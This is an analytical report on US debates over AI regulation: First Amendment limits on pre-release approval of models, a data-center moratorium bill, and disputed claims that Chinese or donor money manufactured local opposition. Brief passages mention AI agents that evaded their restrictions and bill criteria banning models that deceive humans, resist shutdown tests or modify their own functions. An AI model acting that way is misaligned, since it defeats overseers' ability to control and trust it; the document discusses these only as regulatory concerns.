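Requiring government approval before a product's release raises a First Amendment problem only if the product, unlike a drug, is speech. A rule that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, which US courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publishing something from a licensing scheme. To defend a ban, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public. Courts can accept a licensing scheme if it has enough safeguards.

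The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965. Maryland required its board of censors to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, that any restraint before a judge rules must be brief, and that the censor must be the one to go to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Later cases added that officials need narrow and definite standards. In 1988 the Court struck down an ordinance in Lakewood, Ohio, that left the mayor free to decide who could put newspaper racks on the sidewalk. The mayor could have turned down a hostile newspaper and given some other reason.

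The Court is more lenient when a permit doesn't depend on what people want to say. In a 2002 case about rallies in Chicago's parks, it did not require the full *Freedman* procedure, although it still expected clear standards and access to a court.

If Congress copied the bill's condition into a statute without adding anything, the statute would have no deadline, no definite standard and no duty on the government to prove its case. Courts would very probably refuse to let officials apply it to speech. The condition is as poorly drafted as The Dossier claims, but those flaws make the system it warns about unlikely to survive a lawsuit. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a properly designed approval law. They think the bigger obstacle is that federal agencies write rules much more slowly than AI models change.

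### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The first American cases about software and speech involved encryption. In the 1990s the government treated encryption programs as munitions, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a license to publish one he had written. A federal district court agreed with him that his code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also ruled that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on source code, the version programmers write and read, but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version a machine runs. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the decision never became binding precedent.

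Two other appeals courts took a middle position soon afterwards. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the other upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, though it accepted that the program was partly expressive.

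On this basis, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because nobody reads those to learn an idea. They acknowledge the obvious reply that the weights exist to produce language and so may be hard to separate from it.

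The Dossier is concerned with the answers AI gives, and how the law treats them is unsettled. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to hold that at such an early stage. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the words, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review her decision. Also in 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court applied ordinary defamation law, much as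 it would have for a publisher.

Free-speech groups across the political spectrum want courts to protect chatbot output. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in Garcia's case, warned that without that protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI may tell people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the government could then ban chatbots that criticize the administration. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) also concluded that much of what chatbots produce is protected speech.

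Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, compares an AI company to an editor because the company chooses the training data and decides how the model should behave. He cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as expression. The analogy is imperfect because an editor reads an article before printing it, whereas no one at an AI company reads an answer before the user does.

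Barthold's other argument, about readers, is more convincing. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Americans who wanted to read the material had First Amendment rights, even though its foreign authors had none to assert. A reader's interest in an answer about politics is much the same whether a person or a machine wrote it. Some scholars disagree, including the law professor Peter Salib in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, which Mark and Scher cite. Courts will probably protect at least the political answers, but Congress should not write an approval law that depends on the courts to prevent censorship.

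### A model that gives the wrong answer about an election

Suppose Congress copied the condition into law and gave a new agency the power to approve models. A company submits a model, and reviewers ask it whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. It answers that courts and recounts found no fraud large enough to change the result. The agency's head, appointed by a president who disputes that result, considers the answer biased. Under the next president, his successor might object to a different model because it gives too much weight to complaints about mail-in ballots. Because voting is a civil right, either official could write that the model he objects to threatens "civil rights."

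The Dossier writes that such a model "simply never gets approved." The agency could do this without refusing the model, by asking for more tests and waiting, because the law has no deadline. If the model would earn $100 million a month for nine months before a rival overtook it, a company that sued and won after six months would still have lost $600 million of its $900 million. Retraining the model to call the matter disputed would cost the company far less. If it did that, no judge would hear the case, and users couldn't know that the government had influenced the answer.

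A company that did sue would probably win. It could argue that the government had singled out a political viewpoint, which courts almost never allow, and that the law gave officials no real standard. It could also cite a unanimous 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator it accused of using her power over insurers to make them drop it because of its views. The agency would reply that a chatbot's output is a product, not speech, and after Garcia's case the company could not be sure a judge would quickly reject that argument.

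An agency could also have good election-related reasons to hold back a model. If the model kept telling people to vote on the wrong day, officials could check the date without taking a political side. If it broke into a copy of a county's voter registration system during a test, officials would be judging its actions rather than its opinions. The same wording in the copied law would let the agency refuse approval in these cases and over the 2020 answer.

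Both parties have reason to fear such a power in the other's hands, and some officials already press AI companies about their chatbots' opinions. In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general demanded information from four companies because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had subpoenaed 16 technology companies that March in an inquiry into the Biden administration's dealings with them. The New Republic compared the pressure over chatbots to earlier conservative complaints about newspapers and social media. In 1992, a Republican Party chairman had likened such complaints to a coach's efforts to "work the refs." The Trump administration has also issued an order against "woke" AI and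 seeks early access to new models.

Today a company can ignore much of this pressure and accept some bad publicity. It would be far more likely to give in if the same officials could keep its product off the market. The Dossier is right about this risk, at least for an approval law that simply repeated the bill's language.

### Testing abilities and not opinions

Congress could write a law that gave officials much less room for abuse. One possible starting point is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. The program would apply only to systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in 100 days. Spell checkers and most start-ups' models would fall well below that threshold.

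The bill focuses on dangers that have little to do with opinions. According to a summary by Congress Docket, they include loss of human control, an adversary using a model as a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Testers can give a model a sealed-off copy of a company's network and see whether it breaks in, or order it to shut down and see whether it does. A conservative and a progressive tester should get the same result. But the list also includes "significant erosion of civil liberties or markets," which is nearly as vague as the language The Dossier objects to.

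An approval law could also forbid reviewers to consider a model's political, religious or social views. It could require them to publish their tests, and it could let a company release its model after, say, 60 days unless the agency persuaded a judge to stop it. These procedures would meet most of the requirements the Supreme Court set for Maryland's film censors. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the important question is what a regulation tries to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. By that measure, a test of whether a model can hack a power company is much easier to defend than a review of the model's answers.

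The line between abilities and speech is not always clear, because instructions for making a virus or a bomb are text. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. If the danger were grave and specific, courts would probably uphold a law that kept a model off the market for giving such instructions, but the law would still restrict speech.

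Misinformation is even harder to regulate without judging political views. A column in DC Journal cited DeepSeek's chatbot as an example of political control because the company changed it to stop it from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The column argued that safety should be separate from politics, yet it counted "preventing disinformation" as part of safety. Officials who followed that advice would be deciding which political statements were true. An approval law meant to avoid judging viewpoints would also have to exclude disinformation, except about a few plain facts such as the date of an election.

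Some conservatives would distrust even a narrow test because of who would run it. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI safety evaluators resemble the "counter-disinformation" specialists who advised social media companies, and that some are the same people. It cites their former jobs and political opinions as evidence. These might matter if the evaluators were grading a chatbot's answers about immigration, but they have little bearing on whether a model broke into a network. Publishing the tests would also help, since anyone who suspected bias could repeat them.

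Conservatives have also made free-speech arguments against bills from their own side. An article in The Blaze attacked the GUARD Act, a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal to keep minors away from AI companions, arguing that the Constitution does not let governments respond to worries about AI by broadly limiting protected expression. The Dossier's objection to vague approval powers would be just as strong if Republicans had written the moratorium bill.

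### The sponsors' aims

The Dossier infers the sponsors' motive mostly from what officials could do with the power to approve AI. It writes that "none of this is really about safety," citing the bill's vague text, similarities to pandemic slogans and claims about the movement's donors. None of that shows what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want. Vague language is common in bills with little chance of passing, and this one is equally vague about electricity costs and jobs.

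In his Wall Street Journal article, Sanders wrote that a moratorium would give the country time to ensure that AI is "safe and effective," to protect privacy and to "defend our democracy." The last aim does concern speech. He explained that deepfakes let people distort what candidates say, so voters can no longer trust what they see and hear. The bill's findings also quote a 2023 open letter: "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The Dossier does not mention that line, though it is the best evidence in the bill for its theory.

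Even a sincere wish to stop deepfakes can lead to censorship. California passed a law against deceptive AI-made election content, and in 2025 a federal judge struck it down on First Amendment grounds after the maker of a parody video sued. But The Dossier expects officials to punish the wrong opinions on climate change, which are very different from faked recordings of candidates. Sanders also gave far more space to jobs, loneliness, surveillance and human extinction than to deepfakes.

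The sponsors' later proposals are better evidence of what they would do with an approval power. In September, Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the licensing office that The Dossier had expected. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get the department's final approval before releasing them. The Dossier therefore deserves some credit for taking the approval condition seriously when most critics were arguing about water and power bills.

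The September bill's criteria do not fit The Dossier's theory of censorship, because none of them explicitly concerns political opinions. The bill would ban systems with traits that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to help design nuclear or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the launch announcement from Sanders's office, says the agency would watch for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. It justifies the bill by citing hacking, new viruses and AI agents that evaded their restrictions. An official could stretch "deceive humans" to cover a political answer he thought false, so Congress should define it as deception about the system's own actions or aims.

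Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, criticized the September bill for a different kind of vagueness. One trait the bill would ban is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that current models can already automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that people use now. Schlangen also objected that it would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. These are serious drafting problems, and they suggest that the sponsors also write broad language when their concern is safety.

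It is also hard to see why progressives who wanted to suppress conservative answers would choose this method in 2026, when the Trump administration would have run the reviews. The sponsors may have hoped to control the agency later, but they would have taken an enormous risk until then. A much simpler explanation than a plan to censor is that they were careless about how an opponent might use the power.

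### The panel with Chinese scholars

The Dossier presented Sanders's panel as a "bill-promotion event" that revealed the coalition behind the bill. It singled out the physicist Max Tegmark and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Dossier did not name the fourth speaker, David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reported that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and that Zeng and Xue joined online from China.

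The transcript, in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, does not support the description. Nobody discussed the moratorium bill. Sanders mentioned data centers in passing, once to say how much companies were spending on them and once to say that opposition to them showed people were starting to demand a say. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) gives the event's title as "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation," and the speakers mostly kept to that subject.

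The Dossier was largely right about the Chinese speakers' positions. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng is a member, as Sanders said when he introduced them. "Senior positions" is a little strong, since their role is to advise the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen also criticized the invitations. Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

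The Dossier also called Tegmark an advocate of shutting down AI indefinitely and surrendering American sovereignty. At the panel, Tegmark argued for building AI that is "narrow and controllable" and could cure cancer. He expected the United States and China to restrain superintelligence because neither government wants to lose power to a machine, much as Reagan and Gorbachev had limited nuclear weapons without trusting each other. Such restraint would require cooperation but not a world government.

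Tegmark did argue for pre-release approval, saying AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as drug and car makers do. He complained that the government regulates sandwich shops more strictly than AI companies. His examples of products that should fail were an AI that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons, a superintelligence that its maker cannot control, and an "AI girlfriend" for ten-year-olds. Rejecting the last would involve judging what a chatbot says, though to protect children rather than favor a political view.

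Xue made the remark that came closest to The Dossier's fear. When Sanders asked what China was doing about the effects of social media and AI on children, Xue answered that China regulates online information to keep it safe for children and society, and had recently made rules to ensure that information would be "accurate and be true." In China, the Communist Party decides what counts as true about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Sanders thanked him and turned to Tegmark, and none of the other speakers asked who decides what is true.

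## Is the opposition manufactured? Funding claims and dissent on the right

The Dossier's article on censorship also made claims about the donors behind the movement to limit AI. Other critics go further and argue that outsiders paid for the opposition to data centers. They blame environmental foundations or the Chinese government, and The Dossier also blames a charity that pays journalists.

A group can pay for a campaign without creating the opinions behind it. To show that opposition to data centers is manufactured, a critic needs evidence that money or fake accounts were used to campaign against them, and that people would have objected much less otherwise. Tax filings can show where money went, but not whether Ohio residents would have disliked a data center anyway.

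### Environmental donors

The most detailed case that the opposition is manufactured comes from Power the Future, a group that campaigns for fossil fuels. *Manufactured Outrage* (April 2026) argues that national environmental organizations direct local campaigns to elect Democrats and obstruct President Trump, and that most of their donors stay hidden. These are the main grants it traces.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum | Year |
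|---|---|---|---|
| Wyss Foundation | New Venture Fund | $9.5 million | 2019 |
| New Venture Fund | Sierra Club Foundation | $100,000 | 2023 |
| Sixteen Thirty Fund | Sierra Club | $3.84 million | 2024 |
| Columbus Foundation | Food & Water Watch | $6.1 million | 2023 |
| Santa Barbara Foundation | Food & Water Watch | $2.15 million | 2023 |

Hansjörg Wyss is a Swiss billionaire who gives heavily to environmental causes. The New Venture Fund and the Sixteen Thirty Fund belong to a network that distributes money from progressive donors. The foundations in Columbus and Santa Barbara manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays into such a fund, takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go. Only the foundation appears in the public filing.

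Power the Future does not show that any of this money was for work on data centers, and all of it predates October 2025, when Food & Water Watch became the first national group to call for a moratorium. The link to Wyss is especially weak. The New Venture Fund gave $100,000 to the Sierra Club Foundation four years after his foundation's grant, and had 823 American recipients that year. That $100,000 equals about 0.01% of the roughly $1 billion the whole network gave away in 2023.

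The evidence of political coordination is stronger, and some of it concerns the moratorium bill directly. On 8 December 2025, Food & Water Watch sent Congress a letter from more than 230 groups demanding a national halt. One was Our Revolution, which grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. The next day, a Food & Water Watch staff member told NPR that the group was talking to members of Congress and expected a bill soon. Sanders posted his video about a week later, and the group later boasted that he "joined us, too." Its New York organizer called that state's proposed three-year moratorium "our idea."

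Food & Water Watch, a national advocacy group, therefore probably helped put the moratorium on Sanders's agenda. But this was ordinary lobbying, and the group publicly took credit for it. Trade associations also draft bills and recruit sponsors, which doesn't show that the businesses they represent have no real interests.

Power the Future concedes that the residents at town meetings are real and that their worries about water and power bills are legitimate, but argues that Washington groups wrote their talking points. As evidence of a common script, it points to what it calls the "identical use of phrases" in campaign materials from Virginia, Wisconsin and Georgia. The phrases it prints are mostly different. Those about secrecy, for example, are "virtually no public input or review," "minimal public notice" and "rezoning behind closed doors," one from each state. People with the same complaint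 about the same kind of building could easily write all three without a script.

The evidence from Wisconsin is stronger. In December 2025, the Sierra Club's state chapter and three partners published a 34-page guide to fighting data centers. It gave advice on petitions, Facebook groups and letters to newspapers. Opponents of a $12 billion project in the village of DeForest used many of these tactics, and the developer withdrew. A guide can make a campaign more effective, but the 4,000 people who joined the DeForest opponents' Facebook page had to care about the project first.

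The groups mostly do not deny working together. Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition said a national coalition had helped it with organizing and policy guides. The head of MediaJustice, another of the groups, described a working group that shares information. A Food & Water Watch spokesman confirmed that the organization does not publish the names of individual donors. That secrecy can fairly be criticized, though the report does not name Power the Future's own donors either.

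Republican opposition to data centers is the biggest problem for the theory that the opposition is manufactured. Power the Future itself cites a finding that 55 percent of the elected officials who publicly opposed data center projects were Republicans, and notes that a South Carolina moratorium bill had 20 Republican sponsors and one Democratic sponsor. It attributes this to the left "capturing" the right by no longer mentioning climate change and talking about farmland and electricity bills instead.

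Some organizers do choose their words this way. One in Coweta County, Georgia, said that talk of carbon footprints would alienate people there. But he was avoiding an argument his neighbors rejected and using ones they already accepted. In Prince William County, Virginia, the main opposition group backed a Republican who unseated Democrats friendly to data centers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the campaign's purpose is to elect Democrats. The theory becomes hard to disprove if Republican opponents count as proof of how well the left has hidden its role.

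In a similar report, the American Energy Institute counted more than $39 million in foreign donations to 12 groups that oppose data centers. Andy Masley, who thinks much of the case against data centers is wrong, examined the report in August in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026). He found that the donors were European, most of the gifts covered ten years or more, and the money supported climate and other progressive work in general. Over ten years, $39 million comes to about $325,000 per group per year.

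### Journalists' grants and climate alarm

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. It cites Tarbell's own figures, which put the average grant at more than $7,600 per article and the maximum at $20,000. Tarbell also pays the salaries of reporters who work for up to two years at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. Much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, through which Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Cari Tuna, his wife, give away their wealth. Moskovitz is also among the Democratic Party's largest donors.

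The Dossier infers from this that Tarbell steers newsrooms toward stories about catastrophe. Tarbell replies, in the article's paraphrase, that donors have no part in the journalism, independent judges score the applications, its staff do not see stories before publication, and each article discloses the grant.

The Dossier answers part of this well. Whoever chooses which proposals to fund influences coverage even without changing a word, and Tarbell's staff make that choice when the judges disagree. Suppose a charity receives ten equally good proposals, five about AI accidents and five about AI in medicine, and funds four of the first group and one of the second. Every article could be accurate, and readers would still get a lopsided picture.

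But the article does not show that Tarbell chose this way. To show that, it would have to compare the proposals Tarbell accepted with those it rejected, or the funded articles with others by the same reporters. It identifies no funded article that contains an error or promotes a data center moratorium. It also claims that readers have "no way of knowing" why a story exists, although it opens by describing the disclosure line at the end of such stories. The line names Tarbell but not Moskovitz, so a reader would have to look up who funds Tarbell.

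The article's account of Moskovitz's motive is also doubtful. It calls him a major shareholder in Anthropic who wants regulation to keep competitors out. Strict licensing could help a large AI company in that way, as The Dossier argued about pre-release approval. But a halt to data center construction could also hurt Anthropic, which needs more compute to train and run its models.

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* focuses on ideas rather than money, arguing that warnings about AI repeat the pattern of climate activism, in which experts predict disaster, demand more government power and move the date when it doesn't happen. It names people and institutions that have issued both kinds of warning. McKibben published a famous book on climate change in 1989 and signed a 2023 statement on extinction from AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which runs the Doomsday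 Clock, lists AI alongside climate change and nuclear war.

The overlap with climate activism is real but proves little about the dangers of climate change or AI. Some activists did predict climate disasters that didn't happen by the dates they gave, but global temperatures have risen roughly as most climate models projected. Many of the people quoted in the bill's findings, including Hinton, Amodei and Hassabis, came to fear AI by building it, not through environmental politics.

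The article is more persuasive on jobs. Besides the Yale study of the labor market, The Dossier cites Anthropic research, published in March, that found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. The article uses these results against an October 2025 report in which Sanders's committee staff warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The results count against any claim that mass layoffs have already happened, but they cannot yet refute a forecast about 2035.

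The warning from Sanders's committee can be tested because it gives a number and a date, although The Dossier calls such warnings unfalsifiable. It will have been wrong if employment in 2035 is about what it is today. The article also grants that hiring for junior software jobs has weakened, and suggests that employers are reacting more to frightening predictions than to what AI can do. If so, calmer politicians would help young programmers more than a moratorium would. The article does not test this explanation against the simpler one that AI now does some of junior programmers' work.

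### Kevin O'Leary's "cells" in Utah

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from *Shark Tank*, is backing Stratos, a proposed data center complex in Box Elder County, Utah. The original plan covered an area about twice the size of Manhattan. On 11 May 2026, after residents had begun to oppose it, he asked on Fox Business's *Mornings with Maria* which adversary would want to stop America from building its grid and its compute. "There's only one," he said. "It's China."

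O'Leary claimed that his team had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah," according to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. He also named several of their current and former staff members.

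Those accused denied it. Gabrielle Finlayson, a partner at Elevate, told NPR, "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," and said nobody paid the firm for its posts about the project. The Alliance's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the Alliance's tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Millions of dollars from Beijing should have appeared in those filings, unless the money reached the campaign another way.

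On 25 June, O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the groups or the people he had named. Fox then broadcast corrections on four programs. *Fox News Apologizes Over Kevin O'Leary's Claims on China* (DePaolo, 2026) quotes the network as saying that it also knew of no evidence of Chinese funding, direction or coordination, and that it "apologizes for the error." The correction covered the Utah groups and individuals, but neither Fox nor O'Leary withdrew the broader suggestion that China encourages opposition to data centers.

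The Alliance, its founder Josh Kanter and Finlayson sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation in July. Taylor Knuth, a former director of the Alliance, filed his own suit against them in October. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reported that Knuth had left the group more than a month before the May interview and that he says his job leads disappeared because of the accusation. Fox replied that it had corrected the record on every program involved and would fight his suit.

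In September, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the first case. They say the statements were protected speech, and O'Leary argues that no "reasonable viewer" took his claims of Chinese influence as fact (Banta, 2026). That defense fits poorly with how he presented the claim in May, as the result of an investigation. But a court could accept the defense without finding that anything he said was true.

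By June, under pressure from residents and the Republican president of the Utah Senate, O'Leary had agreed to shrink Stratos to a quarter of its original size.

### The wider claim about China

Some Chinese activity is well documented. OpenAI announced in June that it had banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. A private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients probably ran the accounts. Few people engaged with the posts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded.

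In late August, the social network X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate on AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The headline goes far beyond what those numbers support. Elon Musk, who owns X, needs data centers for his AI business, but that is no reason to doubt that the accounts exist.

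Masley's essay, which appeared before X's announcement, examines the main reports one at a time. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mostly promotes cryptocurrency, published two of them. The first, in May, linked the opposition to Chinese state media, European billionaires and a network of American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, a Marxist businessman who lives in Shanghai. It described Sanders's April panel with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as the culmination of an influence campaign.

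Masley accepts that the Singham network is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. The network moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits from 2017 to 2023. But he found that it published almost everything it wrote about data centers after local opposition was strong. He also checked the 231 groups that signed the December letter to Congress and found that two had loose ties to the network.

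The Institute used Xue's opposition to American chip controls as evidence that he follows Beijing's line. Masley points out that Sanders's bill would cut off exports of advanced chips to China, so anyone in Beijing who hoped to influence the bill got nearly the opposite of what Xue advocates.

The Institute's second report, in June, has better evidence. It followed the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small party whose leaders overlap with those of Singham's nonprofits, through 21 local campaigns in 14 states. The report linked those campaigns to $23.6 billion of blocked or delayed investment. In most of them, the party joined a fight that others had started. But in Prince George's County, Maryland, which Reason had offered as proof that communities can protect themselves, the party ran the 20,000-signature petition that preceded the county's pause on permits. The local NPR station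 described the party as the leader of the campaign.

This is the strongest case of a group with links to a pro-Chinese network affecting a decision about data centers. However, the report does not establish that Singham funds the PSL, which is older than his network, and the residents who signed the petition had their own reasons. The report calls American opposition "real and mostly homegrown."

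Masley considers the work of Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, the most serious evidence of foreign interference. Alethea counted roughly 700 references to data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, a small part of those outlets' coverage of AI. The covert operations it described were mostly Russian and included two fake stories about data centers in Armenia. The Chinese material was mostly open propaganda, and much of it seemed aimed at readers in China.

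Masley thinks the alarm came from American newspapers and spread through American social media. He notes that searches for "AI water" first jumped in May 2025, when Bloomberg and The New York Times published prominent articles on the subject. This evidence is suggestive, but he relies partly on his own conversations and acknowledges that a successful secret campaign might leave no trace. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence at Clemson University, told NPR that he could not rule out hidden payments to influencers but that his team had not found much. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a similar view from Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, who thought Chinese state media were "riding that wave" of division over AI but had not started it.

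Politicians have nonetheless built on the weaker reports. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party." His letter cited more than $2 billion in foreign-linked grants, but Masley shows that this figure refers to European donors' gifts to hundreds of American groups over about a decade. *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities in September to examine nonprofits with links to China. Investigators might find more, because they can obtain bank records that journalists cannot. So far, the public evidence shows that some Chinese actors tried to exploit the issue, but not that they changed many minds.

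### The industry's own money

The technology industry also spends money to influence this debate, and more than the Chinese accounts are known to have spent. Sanders put the industry's political spending at more than $185 million. The political committee Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors light national rules for AI over separate state laws. AI companies disagree about regulation, though, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

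Environmental groups spend comparable sums. Power the Future estimates that the League of Conservation Voters spent between $120 million and $155 million on the 2024 elections, all of it for Democrats. That money covered all of the League's issues, and much of the technology industry's spending also concerns matters other than data centers.

The industry's side also uses paid promotion. Capelouto cites WIRED's reporting that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. He also quotes the head of the American Edge Project, who wrote that Beijing was trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves." Facebook, now Meta, helped found and fund the project. The Piedmont Environmental Council ran about 60 advertisements on data centers on Facebook and Instagram that named their sponsor, whereas viewers of a paid influencer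 may not know that anyone is paying.

None of this proves that supporters of data centers are insincere. Political committees often give money to candidates who already agree with them, and a paid influencer may believe what they say. Anyone who rejects donor influence as an explanation for the views of Republican farmers in Georgia should also reject it for a pro-AI candidate, unless there is evidence that the candidate changed position after receiving the money.

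Financial interest helps explain who promotes the theory that China is fueling opposition to data centers. NPR found that many of the wealthy people spreading it have invested in AI directly or indirectly. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups said they had tracked a barrage of messages from bots. They may be right about the bots, but the theory also suits them, because a company that can dismiss its opponents as foreign agents has less need to answer questions about noise or electricity bills.

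### Polls, projects and votes

Opposition is too widespread for any of these campaigns to explain. Gallup found in March that 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed one. The 71 percent figure represents more than 180 million adults, while only a few hundred Chinese accounts have been identified. By party, 75 percent of Democrats and about 63 percent of Republicans were opposed (Fortune, 2026). That gap of about 12 points is far smaller than the partisan gap on climate change or immigration.

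Polls repeated over time show that opposition has grown. The University of Pennsylvania found 61 percent opposed to local construction in early August, up from 49 percent in February and March. Gallup's March figure was more than 20 points higher than Penn's for about the same time, probably because the questions differed. Opposition rose even faster in polls by the news site Heatmap, from an even split among registered voters in August 2025 to 71 percent opposed the following May. In an August YouGov poll, 47 percent said new data centers were bad for the country as a whole, while 24 percent said they were good.

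This fast change happened while companies were announcing hundreds of projects, electricity bills were rising in several regions, and news coverage was growing. Those are large and obvious causes, and a theory of secret influence would have to explain some part of the change that they don't.

Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first quarter of 2026. Its figure for the second quarter of 2025 was $98 billion. These totals overstate what opponents have stopped, because a project counts at its full value even if the delay is short. Tucson, Arizona, for instance, rejected a $3.6 billion project, but the developer moved it to land outside the city and is going ahead. Masley adds that about 30 percent of proposed wind and solar projects also fail, partly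 because of local opposition, so data centers may not be unusually unpopular as neighbors.

Voters in some towns have removed local officials for approving data centers. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed council members in April 2026 after the council backed a large project. Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two officials over a $100 million project.

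In November 2026, 41 ballot measures tested opinion more widely, 21 of them in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. The last three are in counties that voted for Trump by more than two to one in 2024. All seven measures in Illinois also went against data centers. Fox Business, where O'Leary had blamed China, attributed the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

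Towns where opponents had organized were more likely to hold a vote, so the measures do not represent the whole country. But a statewide Ohio poll by Bowling Green State University in October found that 71 percent of respondents favored a temporary ban on new data centers, which suggests that those towns were fairly typical.

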